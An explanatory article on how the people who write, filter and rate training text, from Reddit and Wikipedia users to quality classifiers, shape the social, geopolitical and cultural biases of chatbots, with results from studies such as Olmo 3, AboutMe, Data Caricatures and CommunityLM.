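# How the communities behind training data shape the social and cultural bias of chatbots

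## What do chatbots learn from, and what counts as bias in them?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. These are statistical systems that learn which words tend to follow others from enormous amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, but some groups wrote far more of it than others. Forum users, encyclopedia editors and state newsrooms contribute, as do the much smaller groups who write or grade sample answers. Researchers study how far the habits and opinions of these groups reappear in what chatbots say about social groups, governments and customs.

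### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and the text comes from different people at each one. Few organisations know how to choose this text well, and many of them do not share their methods, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024). The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does share its methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents every stage behind the institute's family of open models, and the institute also released the data. Its data recipe (the list of sources, their shares and the filters) is a useful example, although the recipe of a commercial chatbot may look quite different.

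Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Olmo 3's corpus (its body of training text) holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. The procedure doesn't mark passages as true or fair, so a claim that recurs throughout the corpus becomes a likely continuation.

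| Source | Share of tokens | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 76.1% | Anyone who publishes or posts online |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | Mostly researchers |
| Code from the site GitHub | 6.89% | Programmers |
| Web pages that teach mathematics | 2.56% | People who explain mathematics online |
| Research papers with their formulas intact | 0.86% | Researchers |
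| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | Volunteer editors |

The web share is a filtered selection rather than a random sample of the web. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult sites, duplicates and everything not in English. A program then scored the rest for quality. About 3.2 billion web documents reached the final corpus, roughly one in eighty, and some of the highest-scoring pages appeared up to seven times in training.

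Many developers change the mix of data towards the end of pretraining, a phase they call midtraining. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), they do this to give more weight to the sources they rate highest. This can greatly increase a small source's share of the data. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens includes machine-written questions and answers based on Reddit posts (5.9%) and on Wikipedia (3%). The Wikipedia-based set has 3 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied to the main corpus.

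At this point the developer has a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It may well respond to a question with more questions. The steps that turn it into an assistant are together called post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, a part of post-training, developers collect prompts, attach a good answer to each, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Hired workers used to write many of the answers by hand. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team gathered about 2.15 million prompts. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a log of real people's conversations with a chatbot, and about 107,000 came from two volunteer projects, Aya and OpenAssistant. Other language models wrote most of the answers. The team replaced answers from old OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

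Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between two or more answers to the same prompt, making it more likely to produce answers like the one judged better. Paid raters or ordinary users may make these judgements, but for Olmo 3 most did not come from people. In one set of pairs, the team treated the answer from a large model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as better than the answer from a much smaller model in the same family, without anyone comparing the two. In another set, GPT-4.1 graded the answers. A final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, then relied largely on tasks with checkable solutions, plus a model's ratings of general conversation.

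### How a community gets into the data

Community-shaped data is training text whose content reflects the makeup of the group that wrote, chose or rated it. All text fits this description to some degree, but the term becomes useful when the group differs systematically from the people who use the chatbot.

The most obvious way a community shapes a chatbot's bias is by writing the text it learns from. If most posts about a city's football clubs come from supporters of one club, the model learns those supporters' version of the rivalry.

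Selecting is less visible. Albalak and colleagues describe a filter as a function that scores each document, for example by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article, and a rule that uses the score to decide what to keep, for example everything above 0.9. When the score measures likeness to Wikipedia, Wikipedia's editors influence which of other people's pages are kept. Olmo 3's filter took its examples of good text partly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users answer questions in simple terms, and partly from chatbot conversations. Every quality filter of this type rests on a view of whose language counts as good, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), a study of one widely used filter.

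Selection can also be openly political. Chinese models had written much of the fine-tuning data for Ettinger and colleagues' reasoning model, and the team discarded examples with "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains".

Rating involves fewer people than any other route. A few dozen raters who like a cautious tone can make a chatbot cautious for millions of users. Communities still influence the ratings when a model does the job, because its preferences come from the people and texts that shaped it. Using a model can also add quirks. For example, the Olmo team found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so it capped the difference in length between paired chat answers to limit the effect.

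The distinction matters for any attempt at repair. Recruiting new authors achieves little if a filter then discards their pages.

### Three kinds of skew

Social skew covers stereotypes about groups of people and open hostility toward them. For example, a chatbot asked for bedtime stories about a nurse and a surgeon might repeatedly make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man.

Geopolitical skew is a tendency to favour particular states or governments. For example, a chatbot asked who was to blame when one country shot down another's aircraft might change its verdict if the two countries swapped roles in an otherwise identical story. A consistent tendency for or against a government, group or policy is a stance.

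Cultural skew concerns the customs and values a chatbot assumes when the user specifies none. For example, a user who asks what to wear to a wedding may be told to avoid white, which is good advice in some countries but irrelevant in others. The country or custom the model assumes is its cultural default.

Each of these exists only relative to a reference population, the group of people whose views or shares serve as the yardstick. Suppose a chatbot supports a carbon tax in 70% of its answers, while 68% of a country's graduates and 50% of all its adults support one. The skew is 2 points relative to the graduates and 20 relative to all adults, and a worldwide sample would give a third figure. Similarly, whether the Olmo team's political filter removed a skew or introduced one depends on whose politics count as the baseline, so a study's findings are incomplete unless it states its baseline.

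A skew is not always an error. Researchers are a tiny part of humanity but wrote a large part of Olmo 3's corpus. If almost all their papers conclude that vaccines do not cause autism, and a tenth of the public thinks otherwise, a chatbot that agrees with the papers is skewed relative to the public but correct. Answers to factual questions are better judged against the evidence than against the views of any population. Experts cannot settle in the same way how people should treat their parents or how much to tax the rich, so the choice of comparison population matters much more for those questions. Many questions combine factual claims with value judgments like these.

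### How researchers measure it

Sentence-pair tests look for stereotypes by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, rather than by asking it questions. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that are meant to differ only in the group they name. One pair describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", then repeats the sentence with "male". For each sentence, the researchers estimated P(U | M), the probability of the shared words U given the words M that identify the group. They conditioned on M because "John" is a more common word than "Shaniqua", and comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would partly measure that difference. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence is more probable, and 50% counts as balanced. A similar test, StereoSet, adds a nonsense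 option, as in "Girls tend to be more soft/determined/fish than boys", an example given in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025).

Nangia and colleagues designed their score for models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They knew of no reliable way to compute it for models that read from left to right, like those behind chatbots. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) records that researchers now use the pairs on such models anyway, with ordinary sentence probabilities. Because these count every word in the sentence, the score is again affected by how common the names are. Papers also use different scoring rules. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) used another one on the same pairs, so two published scores may not be comparable.

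US crowd workers wrote and checked the test items, so the test covers only stereotypes that Americans recognise. One pair sets "People from the Middle East" against "People from the Canada", and a model could rate the second sentence as less probable just because of the stray "the". Many items in tests of this type are ambiguous or make no sense, according to *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025), which also warns that such scores may not represent what a model does in use. The score also ignores how strongly a model leans, so one that very slightly favours the stereotype in 60% of pairs gets the same score as one that strongly favours it in 60%.

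In a forced-choice test, researchers give the model a question with lettered options and read the probability it assigns to each letter before it writes anything. For *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries. In one, a military aircraft crosses a border, the other side shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was deliberate. The model must pick the country that acted more justifiably. The result is given in log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), where 0 means no preference. If the probabilities are 73% for A and 27% for B, the log-odds are about +1, which means odds of 2.7 to 1 for A. Log-odds of +3 mean odds of about 20 to 1.

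Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran each scenario with the countries in both orders and averaged the results. They also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that really prefers one country should then name the other, and the main analysis kept only the 31 scenarios where the answer reliably switched. This makes the results easier to interpret but excludes more than half of the scenarios.

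A forced choice between A and B means little if the model was unlikely to answer with either letter. Bladon and Bent therefore report P(A) + P(B), which was 0.0004 for one base model, meaning that nearly all the probability lay on other words. They also acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that this question format does not reveal. A chatbot's written answer can also differ from its most probable letter, because the reply opens with "Sure" or turns into a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using opinion questions and models from 2023. The written answer differed from the most probable letter in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chatbot and 13.3% for the largest.

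Researchers can compare a chatbot's answers with people's by giving it opinion survey questions that a polling organisation, such as the Pew Research Center in the United States, has already asked. They compare the model's spread of answers with that of all the respondents, or of groups defined by age, party or religion. The comparison covers only the population polled, so Pew's US surveys cannot show how far a chatbot is from opinion in Indonesia. Some questionnaires have no set of human responses to compare with. The Political Compass Test, for example, turns agreement with 62 propositions into a position on an economic and a social axis, but the test's makers chose the centre of the chart, and it does not represent the average of any public.

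Wording, layout and the design of the answer options all change the results, which *BiAxisBias* (2026) treats as a reason to test each stereotype under many conditions instead of one. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, put the Political Compass propositions to models in 14 languages with 11 phrasings of the instruction. Even so, one small Llama model failed to give a usable answer 0.5% of the time in English and 29.3% in Russian, so comparing its results in those languages partly means comparing answers to different sets of questions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) raises a deeper doubt about questionnaires. It examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that reversing the order of the options changed the scores. The scores also correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with how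 the models behaved in practice. Psychologists trust such tests for people because people's scores do correlate with their behaviour.

Rating open answers is the method closest to ordinary use. The chatbot writes freely, and a person or another model judges the text. This can reveal tone, omissions and refusals that a multiple-choice letter cannot, but the results depend heavily on the judge. When Wang and colleagues needed a program just to identify which option a written answer had picked, simple text matching was right 55% of the time and an untrained model 35%. Training that model on 1,000 hand-labelled answers raised its accuracy to 99%. Deciding whether an answer is hostile or one-sided is harder, and people can dispute the labels used for training. A model judge that favours long answers may rate them as balanced because of their length. Human raters have their own reference population,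 usually unstated, and a panel from a single country can rate a cultural default as neutral because everyone on the panel shares it.

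## Whose writing reaches the model?

Before a web page can influence a chatbot, someone has to write it, a crawler has to collect it, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Each step narrows the range of authors, and the filters remove most pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used corpus from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, keeping 3.8 trillion, less than 2%.

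### The people who write

Reddit and Wikipedia matter more than their size suggests, because developers also use them to decide which other pages to keep. The users of both sites differ from the general population.

In the United States, 26% of adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 people. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats are also more likely to use it than women, older adults and Republicans. Men make up 63% of people who visit at least several times a week, according to the polling firm Morning Consult. These surveys count readers as well as writers, but only people who post leave text for a model to learn from, and that group could be more or less lopsided than the figures suggest.

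Wikipedia's writers are a much smaller group. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report a little over 600,000 active users, meaning people with an account who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. About 45% of them work on the English edition. In the latest results from the regular editor survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, 80% identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Women's share in the United States was slightly higher, at 16–18%. These shares are uncertain, because The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, found a somewhat more balanced ratio in the raw data from a different survey of contributors.

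Wikipedia exists in 342 languages, but the number of articles in a language is a poor guide to who writes in it. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second most articles, largely because a Swedish linguist's program generates them. Seets and colleagues found that the English edition receives 49% of all page views, while the edition in Hindi, the world's third most spoken language, ranks 25th. The Mandarin edition ranks eighth, partly because China has blocked the site since 2019.

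English is also the most common language in Common Crawl. Olmo 3's developers discarded every page not in English, so for a model like this, the mix of languages on the web matters less than who writes in English. Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, but many sites have a page where the owner introduces themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses these pages to study those writers. The researchers searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for addresses containing words such as "about-me" or "bio", and found such pages on 10.3 million English-language sites. They took one other page at random from each site as a sample of its writing.

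To find out what people did for a living, Lucy and colleagues trained a model to pick out the words people used to describe themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". Another program used place names to assign a country to 63% of the sites, and a check by hand suggested that about 91% of these labels were right.

Organisations, from shops to state newsrooms, ran about three quarters of the sites. Individuals ran the other 2.6 million, and on 1.1 million of these they described themselves as having a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Most sites with a known country were American or British, with smaller numbers from many other countries, including India, Canada and Australia. So even before any filtering, the English-language web over-represents people who are selling something or showing their work. The study did not cover race or gender, because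 people seldom state them on such pages.

### How Reddit's votes became a test of quality

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on a corpus called WebText. The company collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those whose posts had earned at least three karma, roughly the number of votes for a post minus the votes against it. Anyone could have written the pages, but Reddit's users decided which ones were included through their links and votes.

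This method collects only pages that someone has posted on Reddit, and later models needed far more text. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI therefore trained a program to recognise pages that resembled a mix of WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used its scores to sample from Common Crawl. Other developers copied the approach with different examples. The Pile, an open corpus from the same year, used pages linked from Reddit as its examples, and Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023, used pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

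In 2024, Li and colleagues trained a filter with a new choice of examples of good text. These examples made up half of the filter's training documents and came from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that Olmo 3's filter also drew on, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. To compare this choice with older ones, they trained models of the same size in the same way and changed only the filter's examples of good text. They measured each model by its average score over 22 tests, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

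| Examples of good text | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books (similar to GPT-3) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

These differences are large for a change of examples, but the team could not repeat its runs often enough to say how much the scores vary by chance. Text that resembles good answers to questions helps a model answer questions, which is perhaps unsurprising. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than whose writing survives, and Li and colleagues say their benchmark should expand to cover fairness and other languages.

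The new filter also made adding hand-picked sources seem less useful. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training data with Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar text. This improved models trained on three older web corpora but lowered the score of a model trained on the newly filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who looks only at such scores would have reason to drop Wikipedia and rely on the text the forum-based filter selects.

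Other developers soon adopted the method. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes an open corpus that reuses the filter alongside a second one, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports tests with the same two sets of examples. In September 2026, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still described the filter as an efficient method with strong results. Reddit's votes therefore continue to shape open corpora, but less directly than in 2019, when users voted on links to the pages. Users now vote on answers, and a program searches the web for pages that resemble the top-voted answers.

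### How a filter is trained and applied

The filter used by Li and colleagues is a good example because it is simple and public. They started with about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half labelled ordinary. The good half came from the two sources above, with the forum's questions paired with their highest-voted answers. The ordinary half was a random sample of web pages that had already passed basic checks for spam and repetition. These pages were labelled ordinary only because they came from the general web, not because anyone had read them and judged them bad.

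The next step is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two halves apart. This one, built with a tool called fastText, uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document. In effect, it learns a weight for each word or pair, positive if it is typical of the good half and negative if it is typical of the ordinary half. To score a new page, it averages the weights of the page's words and pairs to get a number s, then converts s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A page with an average of +2 scores 0.88, and a page with an average of −1 scores 0.27. The classifier cannot check whether a page is accurate or whether anyone found it useful.

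Finally, the developer scores every page and sets a cutoff. Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. Keeping 15% or 20% gave slightly worse models, with average scores of 39.8 and 38.7. Because the cutoff is based on rank, the developer discards even a clear and correct page if enough other pages look more like a forum answer.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a filter trained on the same kinds of examples and found well-formed text among the pages the filter ranked lowest. One possible explanation is that news articles are common on the web but largely absent from collections of questions and answers, so the classifier learns to treat news style as a sign of ordinary text. By contrast, Lucy and colleagues found that the older filters based on pages linked from Reddit gave news sites high scores. If the explanation is right, the same forum can help or harm journalists, depending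 on whether a developer trains the filter on the pages its users link to or on the posts they write.

### Which authors the filters drop

Lucy and colleagues used their 10.3 million websites to see whom the filters affect. They rebuilt ten filters from published descriptions, including six that measured quality and four language identifiers, which estimate how likely a page is to be in English. For each scoring filter, they considered a strict developer who keeps only the top tenth of pages and a lenient one who removes only the bottom tenth. A filter that took no account of occupation would keep or drop about 10% of the pages from every occupation, but the real figures were quite different.

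| The filter's examples of good text | Often kept in the strict case | Often dropped in the lenient case |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
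| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |

Each filter's results reflect the community that supplied its examples. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and prize winners, and the Wikipedia filter gave high scores to pages by such people. The Reddit filter gave high scores to pages about software and games. Lucy and colleagues found that a page's topic usually affected its score more than where its author lived or whether the author was a person or an organisation.

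The researchers also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored lower under all five of the quality filters that assign scores, though the relationship was small. Many of the lost pages probably advertise services, and a chatbot may be no worse for having read fewer advertisements for home inspections. But the finding fits an earlier result from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, in which Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a copy of GPT-3's filter on high school newspapers. As Lucy and colleagues summarise it, the filter was more likely to rate writing from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality. Differences between advertisements and articles cannot explain that gap, because school newspapers are all the same type of publication.

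The researchers had predicted that organisations would do better than individuals under the filters, because organisations can pay for professional editing. Instead, individuals did better under nearly all the filters, even within the same topic. For example, a set of simple rules developed for the model Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

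The clearest geographical pattern was that filters disfavored pages from Asia. CLD2, one of four language identifiers, was 2.4 times as likely to drop an English-language page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. It dropped only about 5% of pages overall, so most pages from both regions survived, but several other filters showed the same pattern. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about equipment and product quality that scored poorly everywhere. But after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores of any continent under all four language identifiers.

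When the researchers read the paragraphs that the language identifiers had marked as not English, they found that some were in English but full of local names of people, places and products, which confused the programs. Others were in another language, because the site offered a translation or its author moved between languages. Developers usually apply these programs to a whole document, so one Chinese paragraph can make the English around it less likely to be included. Writing in English therefore doesn't guarantee inclusion, and it helps to write as people do where almost everyone speaks only English. Wealth doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

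The study probably understates the effect of language filters. It included only pages that an initial language identifier had rated as more likely English than not, so it missed the pages with the most mixed language. It also tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in a row, and it is unclear whether those filters remove different pages or mostly the same ones. Some writers may be glad to be left out, particularly if nobody asked for their consent.

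### African American Language in open corpora

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar. For example, "He be driving" means he habitually drives, and a speaker can leave out "is", as in "He at home". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American Language appears in 12 open corpora. It used a classifier, trained on tweets, that estimates which group's language a text most resembles, and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely match.

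Documents in African American Language were most common in RedPajama-v2, a huge collection with little filtering, where they made up 0.18% of the total. The share was 0.007% in RedPajama, a copy of the first LLaMA model's training data, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus restricted to educational text. Deas and colleagues conclude that the variety is underrepresented relative to the US population. That comparison is a little rough, because the corpora contain English from all over the world and many speakers of African American Language write in mainstream English online. But the baseline would have to be very different for RedPajama's share, about one document in 14,000, to be proportionate.

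Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4, a large web corpus released by Google. They found features of the language in only 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be African American Language, and in 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The classifier may also have missed some genuine examples, which this check could not show.

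The annotators also judged that 51% of the texts with the right features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. About 70% of these did not seem to be written by a person. Others came from companies imitating the style on social media, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Song lyrics are also overrepresented. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because the researchers' collection of lyrics was incomplete. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in the language of lyrics. A model trained on this text may therefore learn a version of the language shaped by lyrics, marketing and spam.

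The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes. This figure deserves less weight, because they agreed on this no more often than chance. Their agreement on who was a native speaker was much better.

Filters explain some of the shortage. The makers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), found that this list disproportionately removed African American Language, as Deas and colleagues recount. In newer counts, the list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, while documents classified as African American Language fell from about 447,000 to 281,000, or 37%. The list partly worked as intended, since it removed many texts that the annotators considered unsuitable for a chatbot. But it also changed the grammar of the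 African American Language texts that remained. Sentences that leave out "is" were the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

Most developers now use classifiers alongside or instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, although Wikipedia contains very little African American Language, so it is risky to guess a filter's effects from its examples alone.

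The test has two weaknesses. It compared average scores, which don't show how many texts a filter would remove, because that depends on where a developer sets the cutoff. The texts in African American Language were also shorter, averaging about 510 words or word pieces compared with 785. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters they studied gave higher scores to longer pages, so length may account for part of the gap.

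In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared different sources of African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than both tweets and lyrics. Many filters would therefore keep these transcripts, the most natural examples of the language, but they are rare online. The researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do. If so, finding or commissioning better text, with the agreement of the language's speakers, would help more than using a gentler filter.

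### What nobody can check in closed models

All of this evidence comes from corpora that anyone can inspect, but most popular chatbots run on models whose training data is secret. Li and colleagues point out that even the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download, describe their training data only in general terms. Without the data, outsiders cannot measure how much of it comes from Reddit, which countries its authors live in, or how much African American Language it contains. They also usually don't know which examples the developers used to train the quality filters, or where they set the cutoffs.

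Open copies of training datasets give some idea of whose writing reaches a model. RedPajama follows the published recipe of the first LLaMA model, so its very low share of African American Language suggests that LLaMA's was low too. But that model dates from 2023, and Deas and colleagues could study only the parts of RedPajama without copyright restrictions. Commercial developers also have sources that open projects lack. In 2024, for example, Reddit announced agreements that give Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. Such a licence shows that a company can use a forum's text, but not how much of the text goes into training a model or how often the model is trained on it.

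## What happens when a model is trained on one community's conversations?

A web corpus mixes text from so many groups that it is hard to tell which of them taught a model a particular habit. To isolate one group's influence, researchers can fine-tune a pretrained model on that group's conversations and compare its answers with the original model's. Most of these experiments are several years old and used models far weaker than the ones behind today's chatbots.

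### Six communities, one starting model

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned six copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, each on a different set of online conversations. Two sets were about finance, one from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for stock and options trading, and the other from a group of Reddit forums on cryptocurrency. Two were about the pandemic. One came from NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to COVID restrictions that Reddit later banned. The other consisted of posts and comments from all over Reddit that mentioned COVID, so it is closer to a cross-section of the site than to a community. The last two sets came from Ummah, a Muslim forum, and ChristianChat, a Christian one.

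Each training example was a post with one reply, and each model went through its examples twice. Models trained for longer tended to produce replies that didn't address the question and covered only their forum's favourite subjects.

The researchers then prompted the models about 15 social groups, using six templates such as "My friends are XYZ" and "What is your opinion on XYZ?" They replaced "XYZ" with several words for each group, which made 266 prompts. Each of the seven models, including the original, answered every prompt 50 times. A program called VADER rated the sentiment of each answer from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and another, Detoxify, rated its toxicity from 0 to 1.

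| Fine-tuned on | Post-and-reply pairs | Group with the lowest average sentiment | Average toxicity of answers about gay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | None | Poor people (0.007) | 0.155 |
| Cryptocurrency forums | 1.49 million | Muslims (0.158) | 0.229 |
| WallStreetBets | 1.95 million | Muslims and bisexual people (both −0.066) | 0.506 |
| Reddit comments on COVID | 2.81 million | Black people (−0.110) | 0.263 |
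| NoNewNormal | 1.99 million | Black people (−0.067) | 0.308 |
| Ummah | 1.91 million | Gay people (0.081) | 0.166 |
| ChristianChat | 2.45 million | Muslims (0.080) | 0.141 |

The raw scores alone are misleading, because the WallStreetBets model was abusive about everyone and conversations about a disease are bound to sound gloomy. Wald and Pfahler therefore compared groups within each model. In the original model, answers about Christians averaged 0.300 and answers about Muslims 0.170, a gap of 0.13. Fine-tuning on ChristianChat widened this gap to 0.24, while fine-tuning on Ummah narrowed it to 0.03. The gap between Christians and Jews grew from 0.06 in the original model to 0.15 after training on NoNewNormal. The researchers speculate that people who don't believe in the pandemic are more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic.

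Other gaps became smaller. The original model's answers were more negative about Black people than about Asian people by 0.16, and the COVID model's by 0.12. The gap between rich and poor people was 0.42 in the original model and smaller in all six fine-tuned models. In the cryptocurrency model it was only 0.09. So fine-tuning on a community's conversations strengthens some of the associations that the original model already has from its own training data and weakens others.

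The scoring programs explain part of the pattern. VADER treats "poor" as a negative word and "rich" as a positive one, and answers often repeat the words of the question. The word "gay" raises toxicity scores, which may be why answers about gay people got the highest toxicity scores in all seven models. Answers about transgender people mentioned mental illness much more often than answers about other groups, and this finding depends less on the scoring programs.

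Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Wald and Pfahler describe the NoNewNormal model as the only one with an anti-Asian bias, but its average sentiment was only 0.007 lower for Asian people than for White people, on a scale two points wide, and the study gives no margins of error. The model's answers about Asian people were also less toxic than its answers about White or Black people. Sentiment and toxicity results sometimes conflict in other models too. Among the three religions tested, the WallStreetBets model had its most positive sentiment for Jews, but its answers about Jews also scored highest for attacks on a person's identity.

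### Party supporters on Twitter

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared models fine-tuned on Democrats' and Republicans' tweets with what members of each party say when asked. They collected tweets from 2019 and early 2020 and sorted the users by the politicians they followed. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans.

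The researchers compared the models with an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 public figures and groups, from Joe Biden to labour unions. Each model completed sentences such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a program averaged the sentiment of the completions. The researchers then checked whether the party whose model gave more positive completions was also the party whose supporters gave the higher rating. The two matched in 97.33% of cases, or about 29 of the 30 items, averaged over five runs.

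This figure is less impressive than it sounds. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always guessing "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time. A simple search for tweets containing each person's surname or each group's name, followed by the same sentiment check, got 28 items right. So did an early version of GPT-3 with no extra training, when the researchers started its sentence with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The fine-tuned models' score also depended on the wording of the unfinished sentence, ranging from 84.67% to 96% across three other versions. The test checks only which party gives the higher rating, so a model could get every item right and still greatly exaggerate the distance between the parties.

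Jiang and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the completions appeared word for word in the training tweets, so the models were largely repeating what party supporters had written. Each small model was trained on the same tweets ten times, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from three families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on partisan tweets. To study hostility in general, they asked the models to continue the words "We are" and "They are", without naming any group, and pooled the results. A model favours its own side if its "we" sentences are more often positive than its "they" sentences, and it is hostile to outsiders if its "they" sentences are more often negative.

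| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on partisan tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a "we" sentence is positive, relative to a "they" sentence | 1.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Odds that a "they" sentence is negative, relative to a "we" sentence | 1.8 times | 6.5 times |

After training on Republican tweets, a small GPT-2 model completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". The models already favored "we" before this training, and the researchers found a similar preference in sentences taken directly from four web corpora.

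To check which tweets were responsible, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model again with different sentences removed. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, or half of the negative "they" sentences, made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced hostility and favouritism to about the level of the original model or below it. The remaining tweets still came from the same partisans and covered the same politics, so this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The effect came from the positive "we" and negative "they" sentences, which these communities write a lot.

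### Forums where only one group may answer

On many Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman and AskWomen, anyone can ask a question but only members of a certain group should answer. For *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) chose 13 of these forums to represent 11 groups, defined by region, politics, gender or age. They used post titles as questions and the replies with the most votes as answers, collecting up to 20,000 pairs per group. For each group, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, on top of Llama 2 13B. Visitors to their website could compare how the model answered the same question for different groups.

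The answers were often what one would expect from each community. Asked to name two reputable television news channels, the German version named ZDF and ARD, and the Middle Eastern version named Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. Asked about stricter gun laws, the conservative version replied, "No. I believe in more guns," while the Latin American version replied that it wished there were "any gun laws. At all."

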